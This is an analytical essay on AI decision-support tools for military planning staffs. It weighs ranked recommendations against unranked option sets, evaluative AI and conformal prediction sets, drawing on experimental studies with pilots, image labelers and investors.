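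The headquarters has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. These duties rest on different legal authorities and have different measures of success. Every framing from the models sorted the tasks and grouped the objectives plausibly, but each failed in a different place, usually because it wrongly subordinated one role to another. For example, a framing built around readiness might treat talks with the Japanese government as preparation for the next exercise, although the talks have purposes of their own.

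The planners could generate rival framings with little effort and examine where each failed. Denzel rules out poor prompts and poor data as the cause. The planners concluded that no single account fit the mission.

Denzel argues that AI can organize a problem but "cannot rank what should prevail". On this view, someone with authority has to set the priority, accept the risk to whatever comes second and answer for the result, because better analysis of the data would not reveal the right priority. Denzel also complains that models tend to produce evenly weighted objectives, which make a plan look complete when nobody has made the hard choice. That complaint is in some tension with the framings that favored one role. The models evidently could rank priorities, so "cannot" has to mean that nothing in the evidence made any of those rankings the right one.

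The planners judged that none of the framings the models supplied was good enough, but they still made a recommendation. They advised the commander to accept that the headquarters has three roles, each with its own missions and functions, and to set priorities within each role separately. A staff can therefore take unranked material from a tool and still give its commander definite advice. The case is weaker support for showing commanders an unranked set, because the planners did not give this commander the leading framings to choose from. Denzel does, however, recommend that staffs present several framings along with an analysis of where each fails.

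This is one planner's account, with no comparison to a staff that worked without the models. It also concerns the purpose of a headquarters, whereas the brigade at the river already has its mission. The brigade does not have to weigh crossing against diplomacy, but it must still decide how many lives it would accept losing to cross an hour sooner.

The claim that ranking belongs to command is also too broad. Under Army doctrine, the staff compares courses of action, so a tool that helps with comparison does not necessarily intrude on command. Three brigade staff officers who used AI tools in a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, accept that division of labor in an article for the Modern War Institute, but they were stricter about an earlier step. Their plans officer did not ask AI for courses of action and instead built them by hand at the map with the commander and the operations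 officer. They would presumably object to a tool that generated options, whether or not it ranked them.

### When one plan is simply worse

The argument from command authority is at its best when a score contains a choice about values. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes an unfinished Army prototype in which a program learns to fight by trial and error in a simulated village, with about ten soldiers on each side. For a mission to destroy the enemy, the program earns 5 points for eliminating the enemy unit and 0.45 for each enemy killed, and loses 0.50 for each friendly soldier killed. If it kills all ten enemies and loses nine of its own ten soldiers, it scores

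5 + (10 × 0.45) − (9 × 0.50) = 5

apart from small adjustments for movement. Avoiding the fight earns roughly nothing, so the program would learn to prefer the near-destruction of its own squad to staying away. Some commanders would accept that price for a vital objective and many would not. The table of rewards has no entry for civilians.

Other comparisons need no such judgment. Add COA D to the river crossing, at a site farther downstream along a bad road. Compared with COA B, it is slower, costs more lives, gives the enemy more warning and is harder to supply. If b and d stand for the two plans' scores on the four criteria, the difference between their totals is

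T(B) − T(D) = w₁(b₁ − d₁) + w₂(b₂ − d₂) + w₃(b₃ − d₃) + w₄(b₄ − d₄)

Every bracket is positive, so B scores higher than D under any positive weights the commander chooses. Decision theorists say that B dominates D. A tool that presented the two as equals, with pros and cons for each, would have to make up an advantage for D or list none. NATO's exclusivity test would probably remove D anyway, since D has no advantage over B.

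Dominance holds only for the criteria on the list. In an example from *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, one car dominates another until the buyer adds a criterion, and then neither dominates the other. If the route to B runs through a village and the route to D avoids it, D has an advantage that the four criteria don't cover. This is a reason to show D, with a note that it is worse than B on all four, so that an officer can see what the comparison left out.

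Removing dominated plans seldom leaves only one. COAs A, B and C all remain because each is best on at least one criterion. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that this filtering does not supply the preferences needed to choose among the remaining plans, and that the share of plans that remain can grow as criteria are added.

A plan can survive the filter without being a serious contender. COA E might score 6 out of 10 for speed and 2 for low losses, while B scores 5 and 8 and the two are otherwise equal. B does not dominate E, because E is slightly faster, but E would rank above B only if the commander weighted speed more than six times as heavily as losses. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that standard methods cannot distinguish a lopsided comparison like this from a truly hard one. The paper proposes that the software score the options many times, each time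 with a different set of weights that people consider permissible. If every set favors the same option, the software has found a preference, and if the sets disagree, it reports that the choice is hard.

Suppose the commander will let any criterion count for up to twice as much as any other. In the earlier matrix, B then beats D and E under every permitted weighting, while A, B and C each come first under some of them. The tool could rank D and E below B and leave A, B and C unranked against each other. Wang offers the idea as a conceptual sketch for AI systems that make choices themselves. He warns that handing every hard choice to people could defeat the purpose of automation where decisions must be very fast, as in some military uses. The idea therefore suits a planning staff with several hours better than a missile defense crew with several seconds.

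A hard choice in this sense is different from a tie. If a commander cannot choose between B and C, and the staff then finds a way to make B ten minutes faster, the improvement should settle the matter if the two had been exactly equal. A commander who is still undecided therefore never regarded them as equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, describes such options as "on a par" and argues that tossing a coin is not a proper way to decide between them. A matrix that gives B and C the same total therefore misdescribes the choice, and a tool that breaks the tie by a hidden rule makes it worse. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that machines should learn to recognize hard choices and present them to people, who can settle them by committing to one option. But she does not want machines to serve only as aids. Her argument supports leaving some sets of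 plans unranked, but gives no reason to withhold a ranking when one plan is clearly better.

### Options that never appear

A ranking covers only the options that reach the screen. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) treats the selection of those options as a more basic danger than their ranking. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a targeting screen on which the software highlights one building while the aircraft overhead run short of fuel. The commander approves or rejects that target and never learns what else the software considered.

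In automation bias, by contrast, the officer sees the alternatives but discounts them. Talbert's example is the Patriot missile crews of 2003, who trusted automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. This contributed to the loss of two friendly aircraft. In the triage trap, the alternatives never reach the person who decides, so training that person to be skeptical does little good. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must display competing hypotheses, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if that is somewhat slower.

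None of this requires an unranked display. Talbert would let the system recommend a target first and reveal its confidence only after the analyst has recorded a judgment. Ranking may even have helped in one training exercise. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to recognize a disguised role-player and ranked that camera's feed below more confident matches. When another sensor suggested that the person had left the building, an analyst went back to the footage and identified the role-player by an uneven walk. The analyst could do so because the system had ranked the feed low without discarding it. By the same reasoning, a staff may be safer with a ranked list of ten courses of action than with an unranked set of three. However, Talbert's cases come from targeting, where the alternatives usually exist before the software sorts them, whereas in planning someone has to invent them.

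French and Lindsay's option generator would be open to the same problem. They want it to present "viable" and "appropriate" options, and they accept that its programming must balance tactical, operational and strategic objectives. It would therefore already rank plans by leaving some out.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, use this kind of omission deliberately. They built a game in which players fight a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares by choosing, turn by turn, which burning square to put out. An AI agent scores every burning square on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from a small random boost to the lower scores, the player may choose only squares that satisfy

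score ≥ best score − ε

where ε is a margin set by the designers. The eligible squares appear in no order of merit, and the rest are faded. With ε at 0 the player gets essentially one option, and with ε at 1 the player can choose any burning square. A single recommendation and a full set of options are therefore the two ends of one scale, and a designer can stop anywhere between them.

The study had 1,600 participants. At the best setting, they did about 30 percent better than people playing alone and about 2 percent better than the AI agent. This is good evidence that people can add something when they choose from a short unranked set, even when the machine is much better than they are on their own. But the game was a favorable test of leaving options out, because everyone wanted to save as many squares as possible and the AI agent could not drop an option that a player valued for some other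 reason. A planning tool could drop COA B when the commander cares about the village on that road.

A tool can also leave out plans without being designed to filter them. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave language models logic puzzles that had several correct solutions. On puzzles with six solutions, the one a model gave most often made up between 58 and 72 percent of its valid answers, when an even spread would have put the most frequent one at about 26 percent. Different models often gave the same solution most frequently, so asking a second model might not help much. The models could nearly always produce the neglected solutions when extra clues pointed to them. Shuffling the puzzle's presentation also produced a wider spread of answers, with little loss of correctness. The figures do not carry over to battle plans, because the study used puzzles and openly available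 models, some of them small. But a staff that asks a model for three crossings could easily repeat the request with the sites and units listed in a different order.

Some omissions begin with the staff. In another Army War College exercise, on July 1, 2025, students wrote American policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack and left out Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf report that Donovan's output also left it out, since neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. They take this as a sign that such models cannot reason beyond precedent, but one exercise with a 2025 system is weak evidence for that claim. The exercise does show that people and software can miss the same thing, and removing the ranking from the output would not have corrected the omission.

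A tool could at least list, below its main options, each plan it considered and dropped, with the rule that removed it. A program that searches billions of possibilities can't list them all, but it could print its rules and the few plans that came closest to passing. A commander who reads that D lost to B on speed, losses, surprise and supply, but knows about the village on B's route, can ask the staff to put D back.

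## The case for a tool that tests the staff's own preference

A commander who puts COA D back because of a village has knowledge that the tool lacks. Some researchers would design the tool to draw on such knowledge. The staff would say which COA it favors, and the tool would give evidence for and against it without recommending anything. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this approach evaluative AI.

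Miller describes two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you propose, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

Like Bluster, most AI tools that explain themselves give reasons for the recommended option and against the others, so an officer who doubts a recommendation of COA B gets more arguments for B and never learns what might make COA C a good choice. Miller also argues that recommendations fit badly with how experts think. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found that experts first narrow the options by intuition and then examine the remaining ones in turn. In a 2003 study of trainee anesthesiologists that Miller cites, those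 who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If military officers are similar, an unranked list of COAs may encourage them to keep an open mind about every option when they would do better to choose one early and test it.

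Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A brigade's choice of crossing fits that description.

### Testing COA B

Suppose the brigade staff leans toward COA B, the downstream crossing, because it expects low losses there and thinks the enemy's reserve is three hours away. With an evaluative tool, the work might go as follows:

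1. The operations officer enters B and the reasons for it.
2. The tool lists the evidence on each side. The far bank is out of range of the enemy's guns, which favors B. The approach road is soft after rain, which counts against it.
3. The officer asks how B compares with C. The tool sets out what each gains and gives up, including any points on which C is better.
4. The officer changes an assumption, so that the reserve arrives after one hour, and the tool revises the evidence.
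5. The staff keeps B, alters it or switches to another COA. It records the evidence it relied on and why it rejected A and C.

The officer can examine A in the same way. The tool does not decide which COA to examine next, but it may narrow the options. Miller gives the example of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three likely diseases out of seven and shows the evidence for and against whichever one the doctor selects.

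Unlike making a diagnosis, choosing a course of action also means deciding what losses are acceptable. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help determine what the people affected value, so a staff using it needs the commander's evaluation criteria as much as a staff using a ranked list does.

### Evidence for every option

In the most favorable experiment, reported in *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI model's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw only the evidence for and against each of the three prices. The participants did not know that the model was wrong about six of the houses.

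| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence people state and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. People who saw evidence for all three prices had the best scores and took no longer. The improvement was small, but they followed the model's mistakes much less often.

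They also rejected more of its correct answers, so the result depends on how often the model is right. If a is the share of cases it gets right, the rates in the table give these shares of errors from misplaced agreement or disagreement:

prediction: 0.739(1 − a) + 0.178a

evidence for all: 0.533(1 − a) + 0.244a

The two are equal when a is about 0.76, and above that the prediction leads to fewer such errors. This threshold is rough, because people might treat a more accurate model differently, and some who rejected a wrong prediction will have chosen another wrong price.

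A separate experiment found a similar pattern. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people do with about 80 percent accuracy unaided. When the AI was 90 percent accurate, people did better with its recommendations than with evidence for and against each category. When it was 65 percent accurate, those who saw the evidence tended to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did follow the AI's mistakes significantly less often than those who saw recommendations. The better design for a planning staff may therefore depend on how often the tool's preferred COA is the best one, which nobody has measured in real battles.

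### Two less favorable results

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from letting people open evidence for and against by pressing buttons. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. People who saw only the AI's estimate had an average Brier score of 0.173 (lower is better), against 0.200 for people with no help. Those who could open the evidence scored 0.230, close to the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50 percent. The differences among the groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the evidence did harm.

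Only 57 of the 91 people with buttons opened the evidence in every round. When they later explained their decisions, they mentioned 1.6 of the 20 facts on average, compared with 3.1 among people who had no AI. Removing the recommendation evidently did not make them study the case more closely. The task may also have been a poor fit for the design, because it had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other.

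In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a later study of the kinds of mistakes people make, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI assisting them was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given only evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those given only a recommendation took 28.9.

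Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people required before they accepted a theme. If H is the share of real themes that people accept and F the share of false ones, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling true from false, and a lower c means that they accept on weaker evidence. Imagine a staff that approves 80 percent of usable crossing sites and 20 percent of unusable ones, and another that approves 90 and 34 percent. Both have a d′ of about 1.7, but c is 0 for the first staff and about −0.43 for the second. The second staff misses fewer good sites and sends more vehicles into deep water.

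Compared with having no help, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people could explore other interpretations alongside the recommendation, c was still 0.21 lower. Evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their thresholds were no different. This casts doubt on whether a planning tool can recommend B first and then correct for the influence by offering evidence about A and C. However, a lower threshold is not always worse. Without help, people were reluctant to accept a theme, and a staff that rejects too many good sites might benefit from a lower threshold.

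### Building on the user's reasoning

None of these experiments asked people to set out their own plan, but *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that did. In the study, 21 people, most of them experienced investors, managed an imaginary portfolio chosen from 31 funds. Each person used two assistants built on GPT-4o, a now outdated language model. RecommendAI proposed trades at the press of a button. ExtendAI required users to write a plan with their reasons, then returned it with comments inserted.

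People spent 17.5 minutes on the task with ExtendAI and 8.6 with RecommendAI. With RecommendAI, 45 percent of their trades came directly from its suggestions. With ExtendAI, 23 percent of their trades differed from the plan they had written. Both assistants helped people spread their money more widely, ExtendAI slightly more across countries and RecommendAI slightly more across industries. After using RecommendAI, 86 percent felt confident in their decisions, but only 43 percent were satisfied once they saw the results. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67 percent.

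Eleven people preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI, a much closer split than between Bluster and Prudence. Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests on this small group, so the study is stronger evidence of how people work with such tools than of which tool produces better decisions.

### A challenger for the staff's plan

Armed forces already use people to test a staff's preferred plan. According to War on the Rocks, American commanders began to use red teams after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they reviewed planning failures such as overestimating the Iraqi security forces. Unlike a war game's red cell, a red team questions the plan's own assumptions. In 2004 the Army founded a school to train planners in the method. However, *Maximize Your Returns*, an Army War College publication, notes that the Army's planning manual places qualified red-teamers mainly in higher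 headquarters. A brigade may have nobody trained for this, and a planning tool could fill the gap. French and Lindsay also suggest that AI could challenge a staff's assumptions.

The brigade at Fort Polk tried this. Its executive officer, who runs the staff, had an AI tool write pointed questions about the plan and took them to the meeting where the staff coordinates the plan's parts. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The three officers who described the rotation for the Modern War Institute call the tool a "staff coach, not a staff commander". Their account doesn't compare the brigade's staff with one that worked without the questions.

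Questions have an advantage over counterarguments because the officers have to find the answers themselves. The brigade's AI tools produced travel times that were wrong by thirty to sixty minutes. If a counterargument from such a tool had the enemy's reserve reaching the downstream site an hour too early, the staff might abandon a good plan. The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught the errors because they checked everything, but a staff that asks for objections at the last minute may have no time to check them.

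A tool could go further and always argue against the staff's choice. Ma and colleagues tested this in their news experiment with an AI devil's advocate, which criticized each person's first answer even when the AI agreed with it. When the AI was 65 percent accurate, people followed fewer of its mistakes than when it gave recommendations, but they also missed out on more of its correct judgments. They were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy. Such a tool would have objected to A or C just as readily, so a staff that prefers B can learn about B only from the content of the objection, not from the fact that the tool objected. A tool that also gives the evidence in B's favor lets the staff see whether the case against B is unusually strong.

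### When the staff has no view, or too firm a one

This design works only if the staff has a preference to test. A new staff facing an unfamiliar river may have none, and its first idea may be arbitrary. Miller replies that the tool can help people find options and rule out unlikely ones before they settle on anything. The tool would then do part of the option generator's job, with the same risk of leaving out a good COA.

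The tool's comments may help less once the staff has a firm preference. Some investors who had worked out a detailed plan told Reicherts and colleagues that ExtendAI's comments added little, and one admitted to looking for sentences that confirmed the strategy. People who were still making up their minds got more from the comments. Asking for the staff's view first guards against anchoring, but officers can still become attached to that view. A brigade should probably use the tool soon after the staff has sketched its COAs, when it leans toward B but nobody has defended B in front of the commander.

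### Time and attention

The increase in time ranged from none in the house-price study to a doubling for the investors. In Kornowicz's experiment, people with the evidence buttons took about a quarter longer than people who saw only a recommendation. The investors spent nearly half of their time with ExtendAI writing down their reasons. A NATO staff has to give its commander a rationale anyway, so it would already have done much of this work.

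Attention may be the tighter limit. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, by Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), describes a test in which ten civilians guarded a simulated site against five or fourteen threats in ten minutes. An AI assistant suggested the next step and answered questions about it, but did not measurably improve their results or response times. They made little use of it, and it distracted them, especially when there were many threats. The assistant gave recommendations, so this was not a test of evaluative AI. But evaluative AI relies even more on people stopping to ask questions, which suits a planning room better than a site under attack.

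### Reading a preference from the evidence

The hardest objection to answer is that evidence can amount to a recommendation. Le and colleagues calculated the weight of each piece of evidence x as

w = ln [P(x | option is right) / P(x | option is wrong)]

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a tool simulates COA B many times. The enemy's guns are out of range in 80 percent of the successful crossings and 40 percent of the failures, which gives a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. The approach road is soft in 20 percent of the successes and 60 percent of the failures, which gives a weight of −1.10. The total is −0.41, which means B has a 40 percent chance of success if success and failure were equally likely at the start and the two facts are independent. An officer who does the same for A and C can rank all three, even though the tool never displayed a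 ranking. In the house-price study, whenever all three prices were equally likely at the start, the model's hidden prediction was the price with the highest total.

Evidence for and against each option can influence people even if they don't add it up. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant chose medium, but the price was actually high. The amount of text on each side may also influence people's choices.

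One reply is that officers can correct evidence more easily than a verdict. Le and colleagues propose multiplying each fact's weight by a number for how much the person thinks that fact matters. If the brigade's engineers can lay matting over the soft road, the staff can set the road's number to zero, which raises B's total to 0.69 and its chance of success to 67 percent. A tool that only displayed "COA A" would not have shown the staff that the recommendation depended on the road.

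A tool could also hide its preference by showing evidence only for the COA that the staff asks about, leaving no other totals to compare. The staff might then never look at COA C. Miller suggests that a tool could let people choose first and step in only when its assessment differs strongly from theirs. But officers would soon learn to take an interruption as advice against their choice and silence as approval.

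## How a recommendation changes choices, compared with a set of options

The argument for withholding a ranking assumes that people follow a machine's proposal more readily when they see it alone than when they see it among others. A proper test needs one group with no help, one with the machine's preferred answer and one with several answers. It also needs cases in which the machine is right and cases in which it is wrong, because following good advice is not a bias. Few experiments have all of these features. The earliest useful experiments come from aviation, where researchers studied computers that advise pilots decades before military staffs had language models.

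### Rerouting airliners around storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights that had storms ahead. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying behind them. Each used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots to a version:

- Sketching: the pilot drew routes point by point on a weather map, and the program worked out fuel and arrival times.
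- Suggestion on request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- Automatic suggestion: the program displayed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem, and the pilot could still request or draw others.

On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the program correctly proposed passing north of the storm, where there were tailwinds. All ten pilots who got the suggestion automatically went north, as did nine of the ten who could request one. Four of the ten who sketched their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the pilots who sketched had never looked at the winds.

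On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program wrongly treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. One of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, compared with three of those who could request a suggestion and four of those who received one automatically. This result best supports the worry about recommendations, but it is based on very few pilots. If the version of the program made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between one and four pilots would still occur by chance about 30 percent of the time.

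The pilots who took the bad route were still thinking about the problem. Nine of the ten with the automatic suggestion worked out a route in another direction, compared with five of the ten who sketched. Several of them looked at a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, saw no other choice and went back to the program's route. One said afterwards that the western route would have been better. This looks more like anchoring than automation bias in the sense of accepting an answer instead of searching, because the pilots returned to the program's route when another failed. A brigade staff could do the same by rejecting COA C over a fuel shortage and returning to the tool's COA B without checking B's fuel.

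Whether the suggestions did more good than harm depends on how often the program is right and how bad its mistakes are. Let a be the share of flights on which it is right, and suppose that flying between the thunderstorms is k times as bad as taking the slow route. Using the Joliet and San Antonio results, the average cost per flight is

automatic suggestion: 0.4k(1 − a)

sketching: 0.4a + 0.1k(1 − a)

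If the two mistakes are equally bad, the suggestion is better whenever the program is right more than 43 percent of the time. If the storm is ten times as bad as the other mistake, the program has to be right 88 percent of the time. These thresholds are rough because each group had ten pilots. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the tool if they weigh the two mistakes differently.

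On a flight from Portland to Northbrook, the program influenced pilots' choices without leading them into a mistake. Nine of ten pilots in each group that received suggestions took the program's route, but only two of the ten who sketched their own routes did. Most of the other pilots who sketched stayed farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues considered all these routes reasonable and attributed the difference to sketching. To draw the next leg, pilots had to enlarge the map where the shorter route turned close to the storm, and seeing this made them wonder whether the forecast was right. Pilots who were given a finished route looked at the national map and saw nothing wrong.

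This explanation is a problem for tools that generate options as well as for tools that recommend one, because pilots given three finished routes would not have had to draw their own either. If careful judgment comes from building a plan, the remedy is to have officers sketch their own COAs before they see any of the machine's, whether the machine shows one or ten.

None of the pilots received a set of options, so the experiment compares a recommendation with doing the work oneself. Layton and colleagues suggested that the program could instead show the best route on each side of the storm and leave the pilot to compare them. They thought this might make pilots examine the weather again, but warned that pilots might fixate on those routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that the program had proposed a poor one.

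### Instructions and status reports

A machine can also help without recommending an action. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared a command display, which shows pilots what to do, with a status display, which shows only the condition of the aircraft. Twenty-seven pilots, nine with each display and nine with neither, flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft.

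Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with none, particularly if they had command displays or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

For the river crossing, a command display would show "cross downstream", and a status display would show "enemy reserve three hours away". A wrong report about the reserve could still mislead the staff, but an officer might notice that it conflicts with the latest drone footage. An officer who sees only the instruction has to work out which facts it depends on. A pilot has little time to do that during an icing encounter, but a planning staff usually has more.

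The icing study therefore supports giving people information instead of instructions, an approach closer to evaluative AI than to an option generator. The pilots with status displays had no list of actions to choose from, so the study cannot show whether three instructions would have been safer than one.

### How a prediction set works

More recent experiments give people several answers at once. Many use conformal prediction, a method for building sets of answers that contain the right one with a probability chosen in advance. For example, users of a program that identifies vehicles in drone photographs could require that its sets contain the right answer at least 80 percent of the time.

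1. The designers take nine photographs of vehicles that they have already identified. For each one, they subtract from 1 the probability that the program gave to the right answer. A high result means that the program did badly.
2. They sort the nine results: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90.
3. They multiply 0.8 by the number of photographs plus one, which gives 8, and take the eighth result, 0.70, as the threshold.
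4. For a new photograph, the set includes every answer whose result is no higher than 0.70, and therefore every answer to which the program gives a probability of at least 0.30.

If the program gives a new vehicle probabilities of 0.50 for "tank", 0.35 for "truck" and 0.15 for "bus", the set is "tank or truck". If it gives "tank" 0.85, the set is "tank" alone. The user can therefore judge how certain the prediction is from the size of the set, which sometimes contains only one recommendation.

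The guarantee holds on average over many photographs, and only if the new ones resemble those the designers used to set the threshold. It also applies to the set as a whole. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the method does not specify how a person should choose from the set. An officer who sees "tank or truck" knows the answer is probably one of the two, but has to use other knowledge to decide which.

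### Choosing from an unranked set

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to a test of unranked options, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming everyday objects photographed from odd angles and shown for about a fifth of a second, picking the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Some people had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and the rest saw a conformal set that varied in size. Both kinds of set had nearly the same chance of containing the right answer. People could answer outside the set, which didn't show the model's ranking of the answers or its confidence in each.

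People answered most accurately with conformal sets on all three tasks. They did better than people with no help by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, a large effect, and better than people given three-answer sets by 0.4 to 0.7. The three-answer sets clearly helped on two of the tasks, but on the object task any benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. So an unranked set can improve people's decisions, and it works better when its length reflects the machine's uncertainty. A tool that always shows three COAs because staffs are used to three would lose that advantage.

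But the sets helped most when they contained only one answer, which in practice is a recommendation. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and many had just one. Much of the benefit therefore came from recommending one answer when the model's confidence was high and offering alternatives when it was low, similar to what Wang proposes for hard choices.

Withholding the model's ranking may also have made people less accurate. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59 percent of the time, while the model's first choice was right 67 percent of the time. The model was also more accurate than people with sets at classifying names, but less accurate on the object task. Cresswell and colleagues did not test a group that saw only the first choice, so it is unclear how many people would have followed it.

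People seldom chose outside the sets. When the display gave a 92 percent probability that a conformal set contained the emotion, they chose from the set 92 percent of the time. That was sensible because the probability was accurate. A planning tool that offers three COAs has no such probability attached, and officers might stay within its set just as often, with much less reason to. The sets could also mislead people. On several kinds of object that the model recognized poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people without help.

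### One answer against several

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared showing people one answer with showing them several. About 600 people each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter had no help, a quarter saw the model's top answer, a quarter saw its top ten and a quarter saw a conformal prediction set. Everyone could search for any other label. The top answer and the top ten came with confidence figures. The top ten and the conformal sets were both shown in the order the model ranked them, so the experiment compares a recommendation with ranked lists and doesn't test an unranked set.

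Most of the photographs had added effects such as blur, frost or snow, which made the model less reliable. The table gives the share of correct labels. The number in brackets is how many of the ten photographs of each kind had the right label in the display.

| | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard damaged photographs, about 30 labels in the set | 23.6% | 16.9% (0 of 10) | 36.3% (6 of 10) | 45.1% (9 of 10) |
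| Hard damaged photographs, about 91 labels in the set | 52.2% | 40.9% (1 of 10) | 30.1% (2 of 10) | 51.1% (9 of 10) |
| All photographs | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |

In the first row, the model's top answer was always wrong, and people who saw it did somewhat worse than people with no help. People who saw more answers did much better. Supporters of option sets would predict this result, and it is their best evidence in any of these experiments.

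In the second row, the top ten seldom contained the right label, and people who saw that list did worse than those who saw a single answer, even though that answer was also nearly always wrong. This may be because a single wrong answer is easier to dismiss. Sixty percent of the people who saw only the top answer reported using the map of possible labels to find a better match, compared with fewer than 30 percent in each of the other groups that received help. A list of ten can look like the result of a thorough search, so people may stop looking. Three bad COAs might likewise do more than one bad COA to discourage a staff from developing its own.

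More options therefore help when one of them is good, but a larger number alone does little to prevent mistakes. People were still wrong about half the time when they used the conformal sets, which held the right label for nine of the ten photographs in each row. People given a set of 91 labels did no better than people given no help. No commander would read 91 COAs, so a planning tool would have to shorten the list and accept a higher risk of leaving out the best one.

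Offering several answers also made people less accurate when the model was right. On the easy damaged photographs, its top answer was always correct, and people who saw only that answer were right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.7 percent for those who saw the top ten and 79.5 percent for those who saw conformal sets. The small differences in the last row of the table combine these gains and losses, so they depend on the mix of photographs that Zhang and colleagues chose, half easy and half hard. With a more reliable model or easier photographs, people shown a single answer might have been the most accurate overall.

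### When people must choose from the set

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), 2,751 people sorted photographs into 16 categories with the help of conformal sets, which are shortlists based on a model's predictions. Under the strict rule, people had to pick a category from the set, while the lenient rule also let them select "Other" and name a different one. Unaided people were right 76 percent of the time, and the model was right 84.8 percent of the time.

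People did better under the strict rule at every setting that gave competitive results. This is surprising, because the strict rule makes a mistake certain whenever the right category is missing. If the sets contain the right category 95 percent of the time, and people pick it from those sets with probability p, their accuracy is

0.95 × p

p has to be above 0.80 to beat unaided people and above about 0.89 to beat the model. A short list makes this easier, since Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people chose more accurately from smaller sets when the set contained the right category and the photograph was not too easy. Under the lenient rule, people also had to judge when to choose outside the set, and they evidently did so too often when it contained the right category or too seldom when it didn't.

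Although accuracy rises on average, some people who would have been right on their own choose wrongly with the tool. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and finds a trade-off between limiting it and raising average accuracy. Average accuracy is a reasonable goal for sorting thousands of photographs, but it is a weaker guide for military planning, where a commander could lose a battalion because the tool left out the right crossing.

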